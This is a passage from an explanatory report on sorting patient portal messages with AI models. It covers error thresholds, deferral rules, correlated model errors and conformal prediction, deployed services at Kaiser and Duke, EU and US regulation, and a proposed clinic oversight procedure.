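The researchers also hope that telling triage staff about the pattern will help, since most of them probably don't notice it in their own decisions. They didn't test this or the portal changes. A clinic could test structured questions by introducing them at randomly chosen sites and comparing how many urgent messages from each group reach a clinician in time.

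## Whether a system can pick out the messages a person must read

Selective review means sending a person only the messages that a rule selects, such as those the model sorted with low confidence. It is a compromise between letting a model sort every message and having a clinician read every message promptly. It saves time only if nearly all the other messages can safely wait.

How nearly depends on how bad a miss is. Suppose, as before, that one miss is as bad as *k* unnecessary urgent reviews, and that a message has a probability *p* of being urgent. Leaving it for later costs *pk* on average, and reading it promptly costs 1 − *p*. Leaving it is the better choice only if

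*p* < 1 ÷ (*k* + 1)

Basu and colleagues weighted a miss at 25, which puts the limit at 1 in 26, or 3.8%. Hazards made up 8.25% of the Medicaid messages, so a useful rule would have to set aside a group of messages with less than half that hazard rate.

The rule also has to do better than chance. Flagging 70% of messages at random catches about 70% of the hazards, so a high catch rate means little until we know what share of messages the rule flagged.

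### Lowering the threshold for urgency

The simplest rule uses probabilities the model already computes. Software adds the probabilities of the labels that call for a clinician soon and flags the message if the total is above a threshold. The unclear message, with probabilities of 0.41 for self-care, 0.38 for urgent review and 0.21 for emergency care, has a total of 0.59, so a threshold of 0.038 would flag it. The same threshold would also flag a message with probabilities of 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01, whose total is 0.05, but not the one about a mild cold, whose total was 0.03.

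If the probabilities are badly calibrated, the clinic can't use the formula to set the threshold. Instead, it has to run the model on labelled messages and lower the threshold until the model flags enough of the urgent ones.

The high-recall screen in the Medicaid study uses the word-frequency classifier with a threshold at which it flagged 729 of every 1,000 messages and caught 85.5% of the hazards. Flagging the same number at random would catch about 73%. The screen caught 70.5 hazards per 1,000 messages, about ten more than the 60.1 expected by chance.

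The 271 messages it leaves unflagged contain 12 hazards, a rate of 4.4%, which is about half the usual rate but still above the 3.8% limit. If a miss is 25 times as bad as a false alarm, the clinic would do slightly better by reading every message promptly.

The screen would probably do a little worse on new messages, because Basu and colleagues chose this threshold by comparing results on the test messages. The chosen set-up was the most specific of 2,242 set-ups that caught at least 85% of hazards. With a threshold fixed beforehand, the same classifier flagged 91% of messages. The study collected only yes-or-no answers from Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini, so nobody could try other thresholds for them.

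Developers can also build caution into training. In *CRS-Triage*, Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this using records of 418,100 emergency department visits, predicting one of five urgency levels from vital signs and a brief note of the patient's complaint. When they raised the penalty for under-triage from equal to three times the penalty for over-triage, the model under-triaged 34 fewer patients per 1,000 and over-triaged 25 more. When they raised it again to five times, the model under-triaged only another 16 fewer per 1,000 and over-triaged another 34, so each case of under-triage avoided came with more over-triage than before.

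### A confidence cut-off

A clinic can lower the threshold so that doubtful messages go into the urgent pile, or it can use a confidence cut-off to leave the decision to a person. With a cut-off, the system gives each label a confidence score. If the score is at least the cut-off the clinic has set, the software uses the label. Otherwise, a person chooses one.

Qiang and colleagues report good results for this rule. Their model under-triaged 9.6% of patients when it labeled everyone. When it passed the 20% of cases with the least confident labels to a person, the rate among the rest fell to 4.7%. Passing on a random 20% would have left the rate at 9.6%. These figures imply that the deferred cases contained about 61% of the under-triage errors, and the share was almost the same in a second hospital dataset.

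The result depends heavily on how the system measures confidence. The researchers penalized under-triage more than other errors, and the average penalty was 0.406 with no deferral. Deferring the 20% of cases with the lowest top probability, which a clinic could most easily do with a language model, cut it to 0.315. Using the researchers' own score cut it to 0.208. That score combines several signals, including how complete the vital signs are, how long and clear the text is, and whether the vital signs and the text point to the same urgency level.

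A portal message usually comes without vital signs, so a clinic couldn't copy this directly. The score also accounts for missing text crudely. When the researchers deleted half the words, the system's rating of the text's reliability fell to 71% of its usual value, but some of that drop was automatic because the rating is calculated partly from text length. A clear refill request would also lose points for being short.

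Software can also pass the doubtful cases to another model. In *ConfTriage* (2026), a language model settled 76.5% of lung-nodule cases and a specialist model took the rest, with an overall F1 score of 0.882. The study still recommends a way to send cases back to a human reader, because a language model's wrong answers can be persuasively worded.

Letting the model decide when to abstain works much less well. For *Knowing When to Abstain*, researchers deleted key facts from medical exam questions and added an option to decline. People who reviewed a sample thought declining was right for 78% of the altered questions. When the model declined, they agreed with it 71% of the time, but it declined on only 13% of the questions where they thought it should. A clinic using this rule would send staff few messages unnecessarily but would miss most of the messages that a person needed to read. These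 were exam questions, so the rates could differ for patients' messages.

### Agreement between models

Another rule is to run several systems on the same message and treat disagreement as a sign of doubt. Basu and colleagues counted how many of their 13 tools flagged each message.

| Tools flagging the message | Messages | Hazards | Hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 244 | 10 | 4.1% |
| 2 or 3 | 1,250 | 76 | 6.1% |
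| 4 to 6 | 386 | 49 | 12.7% |
| 7 to 13 | 120 | 30 | 25.0% |

Their disagreement rule takes no action on messages with zero or one flag, sends the rest to a clinician, and immediately escalates any with seven or more flags. The rule sent 878 of every 1,000 messages to a clinician and caught 93.9% of the hazards. Sending the same number at random would catch about 88%, so the rule finds about five more hazards per 1,000 messages. Among the messages it did not send, the hazard rate was 4.1%, again slightly above the 3.8% limit. That rate is based on only ten hazards, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 7%.

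The rule selects so many messages because two of the 13 tools each flagged 91% of all messages. The published rates imply that both flagged the same 1,680 of the 2,000 messages. Those messages therefore had the two flags the rule requires, whatever the other 11 tools did. A rule that ignored these two tools, or gave them less weight, might select messages better, but it would need testing on new messages.

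The number of flags is more useful for deciding what to read first. The 506 messages with four or more flags make up a quarter of the inbox and contain nearly half the hazards. A clinician who started with those would reach many hazards sooner, but somebody would still need to read the rest the same day.

Zhou and Li tested a simpler rule on their 300 online inquiries. Two models label each inquiry. If they choose the same valid label, the software accepts it, and otherwise the inquiry goes to a person. Across five pairs of models, between 32% and 43% of inquiries went to a person. The agreed labels were right only 54% to 60% of the time, and accuracy varied widely from label to label.

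| Label both models chose | How often it was right, across the five pairs |
|---|---|
| Self-care | 91% to 98% |
| Schedule a visit | 54% to 63% |
| Urgent clinician review | 24% to 27% |
| Emergency referral | 45% to 56% |

GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B agreed on the label "urgent clinician review" for 66 inquiries and were wrong on 49, or about three in four. Most of these errors were false alarms. GPT-4o-mini rated only ten emergencies too low in the whole test, so at most ten of the 49 were emergencies and at least 39 needed less urgent care than the label called for.

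The most promising result is for self-care. The same two models both chose that label for 53 inquiries and were wrong on three. At most one of the three needed a clinician within two days, since GPT-4o-mini labeled only one such inquiry self-care. One in 53 is below the 3.8% limit, though with so few inquiries the true rate could be as high as about 10%. Zhou and Li suggest trying automatic acceptance, with audits, when models agree on self-care. For this pair, that would spare staff about 18% of the inquiries.

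### The score that assumes perfect reviewers

Zhou and Li report that GPT-4o-mini and Llama, with people handling the inquiries on which the models disagree, could reach a macro-F1 of 0.708, compared with 0.464 for Llama alone. They describe 0.708 as an upper bound because it assumes that reviewers always choose the reference label.

Judging by the published counts, this assumption accounts for most of the improvement. The two models disagreed, or gave an invalid answer, on 128 inquiries, and the hypothetical reviewers labeled all of those correctly. The models were right on 97 of the other 172, which makes 225 correct labels out of 300. Llama alone got 152. If the software had instead sent the same reviewers 128 inquiries at random and used Llama's label for the rest, the expected total would have been about 215. Choosing inquiries by disagreement therefore adds only about ten correct labels.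 The best of the other pairs, Llama with Qwen3 8B, gains somewhat more from this selection. It gets 223 correct labels, against about 205 for random selection.

Real reviewers would do worse, particularly because they would receive the inquiries on which the models disagreed. In *Automating the triage of rheumatology outpatient referrals*, four rheumatologists sorted the same 20 referrals, and pairs of them chose the same category 68.3% of the time. If reviewers matched the reference label for 68% of Zhou and Li's 128 inquiries, the total would fall from 225 to about 184. That comparison is a little harsh, since the rheumatologists were within one category of each other 98.3% of the time, and being off by one level of urgency often does no harm.

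### Why models make the same mistakes

If two models each miss 20% of urgent messages, the share that both miss is 4% if their mistakes are unrelated and 20% if they miss the same messages. Real pairs of models fall somewhere between those two figures.

Models make some of the same mistakes partly because they are trained on much of the same text. They also receive the same message, so they all lack any fact the patient left out. Unclear instructions, if given to all of them, can also cause the same errors.

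In the Medicaid study, Claude and GPT-5.5 missed the same 102 of the 165 hazards, compared with about 79 expected if their mistakes had been unrelated. Hazards made up 6.8% of the messages that Claude left unflagged and 6.3% of those that neither Claude nor GPT-5.5 flagged. Flagging every message that either Claude or Gemini flagged caught no more hazards than using Claude alone.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that in tests outside medicine, too, models often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. Two models from different companies, Google and Writer, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong. A clinic therefore can't count on a second supplier's model for an independent opinion.

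Adding more models may not solve this either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but a vote can't identify which one. Majority voting is also a poor choice for triage because it overrules a lone model that detects a serious problem the others miss.

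A cheaper version of the rule is to ask one model the same question many times. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, collected 50 answers per question on hard science and mathematics problems. On the science test, the answers were highly consistent in 77% of cases, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong. This shows that a model can reliably repeat a mistake, but the questions were deliberately difficult, so the error rate is a poor guide to how often this would happen with ordinary messages.

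### Sets of labels with a coverage guarantee

Conformal prediction gives each message a set of possible labels instead of one, and guarantees how often the set will include the right label. A clinic could set it up in four steps:

1. Collect *n* messages with reference labels that the model has not learned from.
2. Give each message a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to its reference label. A high score means the right label surprised the model.
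3. Choose an acceptable error rate *α*, sort the scores from low to high, and take the one in position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up. Call it *q*. With 99 messages and *α* = 0.10, *q* is the 90th score.
4. For a new message *x*, keep every label *y* whose score is no higher than *q*:

C(*x*) = {*y* : 1 − p(*y* | *x*) ≤ *q*}

The right label will then be in the set at least 1 − *α* of the time, here 90%, even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated. Suppose *q* is 0.65, so the set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.35. The set for the unclear message, with probabilities of 0.41, 0.38 and 0.21, is {self-care, urgent review}, and the set for the mild cold is {self-care}. A person reads any message whose set contains a label other than self-care. If the supplier hides the probabilities, the clinic can ask the model repeatedly and use each label's share of the answers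 instead, as *Mind the Gap* (2025) does for clinical questions.

The guarantee covers all messages together, so it may not hold for the urgent ones. In the Medicaid data, a system that always returned the single label "no hazard" would satisfy a 90% guarantee while missing every hazard. A clinic can fix this by running the four steps separately for urgent messages. To guarantee that the set will include "urgent" for 99% of them, it needs at least 99 labelled urgent messages, which means labelling about 1,200 messages at the Medicaid prevalence. With only 99, *q* is the highest score among them, so a single odd message could make the system flag nearly everything.

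A guarantee about sets of labels also does not extend to the labels that the software accepts without review, as *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) points out. Suppose 500 of 1,000 messages get a single label, which the software accepts, and the rest get several. With 90% coverage, 100 of the 1,000 sets can lack the right label. If all 100 are single labels, a fifth of the 500 accepted labels are wrong.

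A stronger guarantee requires larger sets of possible answers. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) notes that a system asked for 100% confidence would have to list every possible answer. In *A Leakage-Proof Benchmark and Conformal Selective Triage for Electrohysterogram-Based Preterm Birth Prediction* (2026), the sets included the true outcome about 90% of the time, as intended, but 72.7% of them contained both possible outcomes. Those sets accurately reflected how little the data could settle, but a doctor would learn nothing from them, and a person would still have to decide those cases.

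Some large prediction sets don't reflect doubt among experts. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared prediction sets with labels from several experts per image and found that the sets often included unlikely categories. When a clinic uses such sets to sort patient messages, each unnecessary "urgent" label gives staff another message to read.

Sets can also stay small when they should grow. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, deleting essential facts from the questions enlarged the sets much less than adding an option to decline did. A vague patient message could therefore get a single confident label, and the 90% guarantee would still hold if such failures were rare enough overall.

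The guarantee also assumes that new messages resemble the ones used to set *q*. Statisticians call this assumption exchangeability, meaning that the order in which the messages arrived should carry no information. A flu season, a new clinic or a redesigned portal form would break it. In *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift*, the sets included the right diagnosis for 90.4% of skin images like those used for calibration, but for 84.2% of images from a different collection.

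That system's selection rule, which drew on more than the sets, detected some of the change. It kept 32% of the familiar cases but only 12% of the unfamiliar ones, and left the rest for specialists or further checks. But the error rate among the cases it kept rose from about 2% to 7%. A clinic would need to label fresh messages regularly and recalculate *q*. The guarantee would be least dependable just after a change, before anyone had labelled enough new messages.

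### Asking the patient

All these rules use only the text the patient has already sent, so none can pick out the ten seriously ill patients among 100 who write "I just feel off". Software might be able to pick them out by asking each patient for the most important missing fact, waiting a fixed time for a reply, and labeling the message and the answer together. If no answer came, a nurse would take over.

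Suppose 80 of the 100 patients reply, including eight of the ten who are seriously ill. Seven of those eight give a worrying answer, and so do seven of the 72 others. A nurse then contacts these 14 patients and the 20 who didn't reply, so she speaks to 34 people instead of 100 and reaches nine of the ten who are seriously ill. These invented numbers show why it matters how the software treats patients who don't reply. If it treated no reply as reassurance, the nurse would contact only the 14 patients and reach seven of the ten who are seriously ill.

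Choosing what to ask a patient is hard. *Linking Knowledge to Care* (2026) presents a system that generates questions from the patient's record and possible diagnoses. For a test message about sharp stomach pains and gas, a generic question would be how long the symptoms have lasted. The system also asked about unintentional weight loss, as did the reference list of questions. *ELICITED* (2026) measures which facts models obtain when they act as triage clinicians, and how those facts change a separate reader's view of urgency. The share of questions about symptom details varied most between models, from about 12% to 22%.

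Even very recent models depend on what patients volunteer. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) tested the GPT-6 family with simulated users. On health tasks, the models scored 9 to 12 points higher with a receptive, informed patient than with one who left more unsaid. In one pair of conversations about eyesight, the informed patient mentioned an earlier uncorrected vision problem, and GPT-6 Sol used that information. With the other patient, Sol gave the focused answer the patient had asked for and did not obtain some of the history. Patients who write briefly may therefore benefit least from such a system.

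The model then has to use the answer. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) tracked models' urgency ratings through 425 simulated conversations between nurses and patients and 50 written by clinicians. The ratings depended too much on the first complaint and too little on later information. If a model has already rated the sore calf "non-urgent", an answer mentioning a recent operation may not raise the rating enough. Having the model label the original message and the answer together, without seeing its first label, might help, though the study's results suggest that the opening complaint would still influence the rating too much.

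Symptom checkers that ask questions from written medical rules are an older kind of software, and they give some idea of what good questions can achieve. *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* tested one on cases based on past triage failures. The checker gave the right urgency in 356 of 390 trials (91%), too high a level in nine and too low a level in 25. All 25 low ratings came from four cases. In two of them, the software never asked the necessary questions because its rules had gaps. Such errors affect every patient with the same problem, but a developer can find the gap and fill it, which is much harder with a language model.

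Nobody seems to have tested follow-up questions on real portal messages and counted the hazards still missed. Basu and colleagues left follow-up questions for later work because their test messages were not linked to the rest of each conversation.

Asking the patient a question can also be the wrong response, because it can delay urgent care. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026), a clinician judged whether models were right to put off a decision. In one case the clinician agreed, because the illness needed time to show itself. In another, the model hedged so much that the clinician read its answer as a deferral, although the patient needed an urgent recommendation. A clinic can reduce this risk by applying the urgency threshold first and sending questions only to patients whose messages fall below it. A nurse can then see a message about crushing chest pain without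 waiting for the patient to say how long it has lasted.

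## What working services and the law require of human reviewers

Clinics that already sort messages with software still have nurses or doctors handle the inbox, and use the labels mainly to change the order in which they open messages. These clinics have published mostly figures on speed, and much less on how many urgent messages the software missed. AI-specific law doesn't yet fill that gap, because the European Union's rules on human oversight won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest and the main US rules don't mention message sorting.

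### Southern California's message hub

Until the Southern California Permanente Medical Group introduced its Smart Messaging Tool in March 2023, its portal relied on patients to report how urgent their messages were. The tool labels each message by topic and flags serious symptoms, such as chest pain or shortness of breath, so clinicians see those messages first. Many messages go to a Centralized Messaging Hub, whose clinicians can handle a wide range of requests.

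The group published an evaluation in *JAMA Network Open* covering the tool's first two years and more than 3 million messages. TechTarget reports that the tool was 81% accurate, compared with 44% for patients' own ratings of urgency, and that the time to answer a high-acuity message fell from 22 hours to 5. The developers set the tool to accept more false alarms on high-acuity labels, reasoning that missing an urgent message is worse than raising a false alarm. They acknowledge that this lowered its scores on conventional measures.

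A fall of 17 hours is a large improvement, but the hub may account for much of it, since it put extra clinicians on the same messages. The 44% is also a weak comparison, because it shows that patients judge urgency poorly, not that the tool matches a triage nurse. TechTarget doesn't report the tool's sensitivity. If the 5-hour average covers only messages the tool flagged, it leaves out the patients the tool missed. With a sensitivity of 0.80 and the old 22-hour wait for missed messages, the average for all urgent messages would be 8.4 hours.

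The tool is probably not a large language model. TechTarget and The Permanente Federation's *How an AI-powered messaging tool puts patient safety to the top* both describe it as natural language processing, a broad term for software that analyses text, and TechTarget mentions language models only as tools other clinicians use to draft replies. The results therefore support backing a cautious sorting tool with a staffed hub, but they are little evidence of how well a language model would do in the same role.

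The group's sister organisation in Northern California divides the work similarly, with a regional team that includes teleservice representatives, pharmacists and doctors, according to the Kaiser Permanente Division of Research.

### Duke's nurses and Duke's telephone agent

Duke Endocrinology, a specialty practice in North Carolina, uses a language model to categorize patient portal messages. A team of triage nurses receives every message first, answers what it can and forwards the rest. The model is connected to the clinic's health record, so the nurses can see each message's predicted category before they open it. This lets them sort the inbox by category and handle similar requests together.

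DIHI, the Duke innovation institute that helped build the system, reports that the average turnaround fell from about three days to one. This figure comes from the triage team's own observations, and the formal evaluation was still under way in February 2026. DIHI gives no error rate for the labels and no count of urgent messages that waited too long.

A nurse still opens every message, so a wrong label can delay a message but shouldn't lose it. That delay could matter. If the model files the message about seizure medicine and two blackouts under refills, nobody reads about the blackouts until a nurse gets to the refills.

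Duke also wants the software to send scheduling requests, prior authorisations (insurers' advance approvals) and forms straight to other staff. That would save the nurses far more time but remove the only check on those messages.

At Duke Cancer Institute, an AI voice agent called Sage, made by Ellipsis Health, answers patients' telephone calls, collects the first details and filters out requests that don't need a nurse. In December 2026 the institute announced that it would extend the agent to all eight of its sites. During the pilot, the share of calls going straight to a nurse fell by almost two-thirds (Hughes, 2026, *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line*). It fell from 75% to 26%, and the institute expects to save 7,200 staff hours a year (Yesil, 2026, *AI Voice Agents Cut Nurse Triage Workload*).

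So 490 of every 1,000 callers no longer go straight to a nurse. If 1% of them had a symptom that a nurse should have heard about, that would be about five patients per 1,000 calls. Yesil warns that fewer calls to nurses doesn't mean safer decisions, and gives the example of a low-grade fever, which can be the first sign of a life-threatening infection during chemotherapy. Unlike a tool that only labels messages, a voice agent can at least ask a caller about fever.

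| Service | Where the clinician comes in | Reported result | Missing from the accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern California Permanente | Hub clinicians and doctors see flagged messages first | 22 hours to 5 for high-acuity messages | Share of urgent messages missed |
| Duke Endocrinology | Nurses open every message, with the label already visible | About three days to one, as observed by the team | Label errors, comparison group |
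| Duke Cancer Institute | Nurses take calls that the agent passes on | Direct calls to nurses down from 75% to 26% | Symptoms missed in diverted calls |

### Emergency triage in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties on uses of AI that it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists many of them. Point 5(d) covers systems that classify emergency calls or set priorities for dispatching emergency services, "as well as of emergency healthcare patient triage systems" (reprinted in Springlex, 2024). The last phrase is awkwardly worded, and its scope is unclear.

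In May 2026, the European Commission published draft guidelines on classifying high-risk AI systems. The examples in its *Essential Services* include software that prioritises patients in an emergency department and a chatbot that judges urgency for an emergency mental health service. Appointment scheduling is outside point 5(d), partly because it doesn't relate to life-threatening emergencies.

None of the examples involves a clinic's message portal. The closest example is software that listens to emergency calls waiting in a queue and alerts the call-taker if one sounds life-threatening. It counts as high-risk even though a person makes the decision. A sorter that looks for strokes among portal messages does much the same job, but in a service that isn't meant for emergencies. A supplier could reasonably argue that such a sorter is exempt, though the argument is weaker if one of its labels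 is "emergency referral".

There is a stronger case that a tool that only routes messages is not high-risk. The draft makes a similar distinction under point 5(a), on eligibility for public benefits and services, including healthcare. That point covers software that evaluates applications and ranks them when capacity is limited, because this affects when people get help, but not software that only names the person who should assess an application. By analogy, a "refill" label would be low-risk, but an "urgent" label might not be. However, a routing label can also delay care, as the refill message that mentioned blackouts shows, and the draft doesn't discuss that case.

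A message sorter can also be high-risk if it qualifies as a medical device that needs an outside body's approval. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) notes that an emergency triage tool can fall under both the medical device rules and the AI Act, and that adding a clinician's review doesn't change the classification. Human oversight is a duty that follows from being high-risk, so a supplier can't use it to avoid the label. The EU draft guidelines are not binding.

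None of these duties applies yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. For AI in products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

### What the human oversight article demands

Article 14 is the part of the Act that deals with reviewers. Suppliers must build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it while it runs. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, those people must be able to:

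- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse an output
- halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar

The article requires people to confirm each output only for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, where two people must normally verify a match before anyone acts on it. A clinic could therefore comply while leaving most of a sorter's labels unchecked, provided the overall oversight matched the risk.

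The law does not set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. Staying aware of automation bias is a weak safeguard on its own, given that physicians with 20 hours of AI training still scored worse when a model's advice contained errors. The duty to watch for malfunctions is more useful, because a clinic can hardly meet it without checking a sample of the model's labels.

### Rules in the United States

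US federal law addresses human review through its definition of a medical device. Section 520(o) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act excludes software for administrative support, including appointment schedules, from that definition. It also excludes some software that advises health professionals, if they can independently review the basis for its recommendations and don't have to rely mainly on them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains this second exclusion in its guidance on clinical decision support, which it revised in January 2026.

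A tool that only sends form requests to the forms desk looks like administrative support, but an urgency label is harder to classify. A nurse who sees "non-urgent" beside the full message can read the text and disagree, although a label without an explanation gives her no reasoning to review. If the software moves the message to a clerk's queue, no health professional reviews the message or the label, and the exclusion for decision support fits poorly. The exclusion also doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, so a sorter that examined a patient's photograph of a rash would probably not qualify.

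The FDA's 2022 version of the guidance also put software for time-critical decisions outside the exclusion. Under a strict reading, this could include a sorter meant to find strokes. A supplier would presumably reply that the sorter only changes the order in which messages are read and that a nurse makes the decision.

The federal non-discrimination rule for health care, issued under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, is probably the closest fit. It bars providers that receive federal money from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools", which it defines broadly as tools that support clinical decision-making. From May 2025 it required those providers to make reasonable efforts to find tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as inputs, and to reduce the resulting risk of discrimination.

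An urgency sorter is very likely covered, because deciding which patient a nurse should see first is a clinical decision. The Department of Health and Human Services said when it issued the rule that scheduling and billing tools are not covered, which would leave out most pure routing. Providers have a duty to search for risky tools, but a provider that checks only the list of input fields could overlook a language model that receives only a message. Such a model has no field for race or sex, although the message's wording may reveal both. The general ban on discrimination still applies to it. The rule doesn't require anyone to review individual labels.

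State laws on AI in patient communication mostly concern what the patient receives. California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, requires a disclaimer and instructions for reaching a person when generative AI writes a message about a patient's clinical information, unless a licensed professional has reviewed it. The law doesn't cover sorting that only produces a label for staff, because the label isn't a message to the patient, but it would probably cover a system that writes back to ask about recent surgery. A broader Texas law, in force since January 2026, requires providers to disclose the use of AI in relation to a health care service. This might cover sorting, but disclosure doesn't ensure that anyone checks the system's work.

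### Reporting errors

Until recently, US hospitals had no central, health-specific place to report a wrong AI output. In August 2026, ECRI, a nonprofit that studies patient safety, extended its Problem Reporting Network to errors involving AI (ECRI, 2026). Clinicians and hospitals can report malfunctions and near misses as well as harm. In message triage, a near miss might be a "non-urgent" label that a nurse corrected before it caused harm.

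Pennic (2026) reports in *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions* that ECRI also surveyed 124 hospital leaders responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the past year, 31% had come across an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, and 9% said an error had reached a patient or influenced a decision about care. Another 35% were unsure either whether errors had occurred or whether errors had reached patients, but the article is inconsistent about which.

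These are percentages of leaders, not of outputs, so they can't be used to calculate an error rate. Respondents most often encountered AI scribes, which write up consultations, so their answers may have had little to do with message sorters. The large number of unsure leaders is still informative, because it is their job to know.

A reporting network will probably be worse at finding wrong triage labels than at finding other AI errors. A nurse may notice that an AI-written visit note lists a drug the patient never took. But if a message about a swollen calf waits two days and the patient goes to an emergency department instead, staff may not link the delay to the label. Voluntary reports also don't show how many messages were sorted in total, so they can't be used on their own to calculate an error rate.

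ECRI has an FDA contract to help develop a way of measuring how AI devices perform in hospitals over time. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) gives no timetable or contract value. Because the contract concerns devices, it may leave out message sorters that the FDA doesn't regulate.

ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, doubts the value of nominal human review. A hospital can require a clinician to look at an X-ray that an AI has read, but it can't learn from a quick glance how often its clinicians catch serious errors. Schabacker wants hospitals to decide in advance who has authority over the tool. Health Data Management explains that this means establishing who can override a single output, who can suspend the tool across a unit, and who decides when it is safe to restart.

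The American Medical Association took a similar position on responsibility in a November 2026 brief, which gives physicians, developers and health care organisations separate duties for clinical AI, according to Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*. Under this division, a nurse who accepts a wrong label in a busy hour would not be the only person responsible for it.

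### An oversight procedure with numbers

A clinic could combine these pieces into its own procedure. The version below is for a clinic that receives 1,000 messages a week, 8.25% of them urgent, and uses a sorter that just meets the Medicaid study's standard of 0.80 for both sensitivity and specificity. The time limits and stopping points are proposals that no service has tested together.

| Task | Who does it | When |
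|---|---|---|
| Open each flagged message and contact the patient if a deciding fact is missing | Triage nurse | Within one hour, with an on-call nurse outside opening hours |
| Open each unflagged message | Triage nurse | Same working day |
| Recheck 75 random unflagged messages without seeing the labels | A second clinician | Weekly |
| Recheck 30 more unflagged messages from each smaller patient group | A second clinician | Weekly |
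| Plant 50 urgent messages wrongly labelled "non-urgent" | Patient safety lead | Spread over each quarter |

The one-hour limit is stricter than Southern California's 5 hours because it applies to opening a message, not answering it. About 250 flagged messages a week is 50 per working day, or roughly six an hour. Reading those six takes around three minutes, though phoning patients takes much longer.

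For every message, the clinic logs the model's label, the nurse's own judgement and the time she opened it. It counts missed urgent messages, false alarms and late openings separately by race, language, insurance, age and sex. It should also count them by message length, because staff already respond less to short messages.

Four results would lead the clinic to suspend the tool or investigate it.

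To check whether the tool misses too many urgent messages overall, the second clinician rechecks 300 random unflagged messages over each four-week period. If the tool still meets the standard, six or seven should be urgent. The clinic suspends the tool if the count reaches 13. A tool that meets the standard would reach 13 by chance in about 2% of periods, or once every four or five years. A tool that did as poorly as GPT-5.5 did on the Medicaid messages would reach it in about 96% of periods. But if sensitivity fell from 0.80 to 0.60, the rule would catch the change in any one period only about half the time. Reading unflagged messages the same day limits the harm in the meantime.

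Rechecking 30 messages a week from one group gives 390 in a quarter, which should include eight or nine urgent messages. A count of 15 suggests that the tool is missing far more urgent messages in that group than expected. If the true rate had doubled, the count would reach 15 about three times in four. With five groups, however, chance alone would bring at least one of them to 15 about once every seven quarters. The clinic should therefore recheck a fresh batch from that group within two weeks, and suspend the tool if the excess persists. Without the additional rechecks, a group that sends a tenth of the messages would take a year to reach 390.

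The clinic suspends the tool if staff correct fewer than 20 of the 50 planted errors. A nurse with a true correction rate of 30% would miss about as many hazards with this sorter as the average physician in the Medicaid study did alone, so the tool would not improve safety. Staff with that rate would correct fewer than 20 about nine times in ten, while staff with a 60% rate almost never would.

If a wrong label delays even one message and the patient suffers serious harm, the clinic suspends the tool immediately and investigates the cause afterwards. It also reports the case to ECRI and the supplier. It reports near misses to ECRI too, but keeps using the tool.

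Any nurse can override a label, and the lead nurse on shift can suspend the tool for the whole clinic. Only the medical director can restart it, after clinicians have labelled a new sample and the tool has passed a test on it. A new version of the model must pass the same test before the clinic uses it. While the tool is off, nurses read all messages promptly in order of arrival. At half a minute a message, that takes a little over eight hours a week, and the clinic needs to know in advance who would do it. A practice run once or twice a year would show whether the plan works.

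The limits of 13 and 15 depend on how common urgent messages are, so a clinic with a different share of urgent messages has to recalculate them. The rechecks take about 40 minutes a week for the random sample and 15 for each group.

The tool saves no reading time under this procedure, because a nurse still opens all 1,000 messages, but patients with urgent problems hear from her sooner. A clinic that wants clerks to open some messages first, as Duke plans for scheduling and forms, could begin with one category. If a clinician rechecks 300 messages from that category and finds nothing urgent, the true rate of urgent messages is probably below 1%. Clerks could then take over the category while weekly rechecks continue, and hand it back to the nurses if an urgent message turned up.
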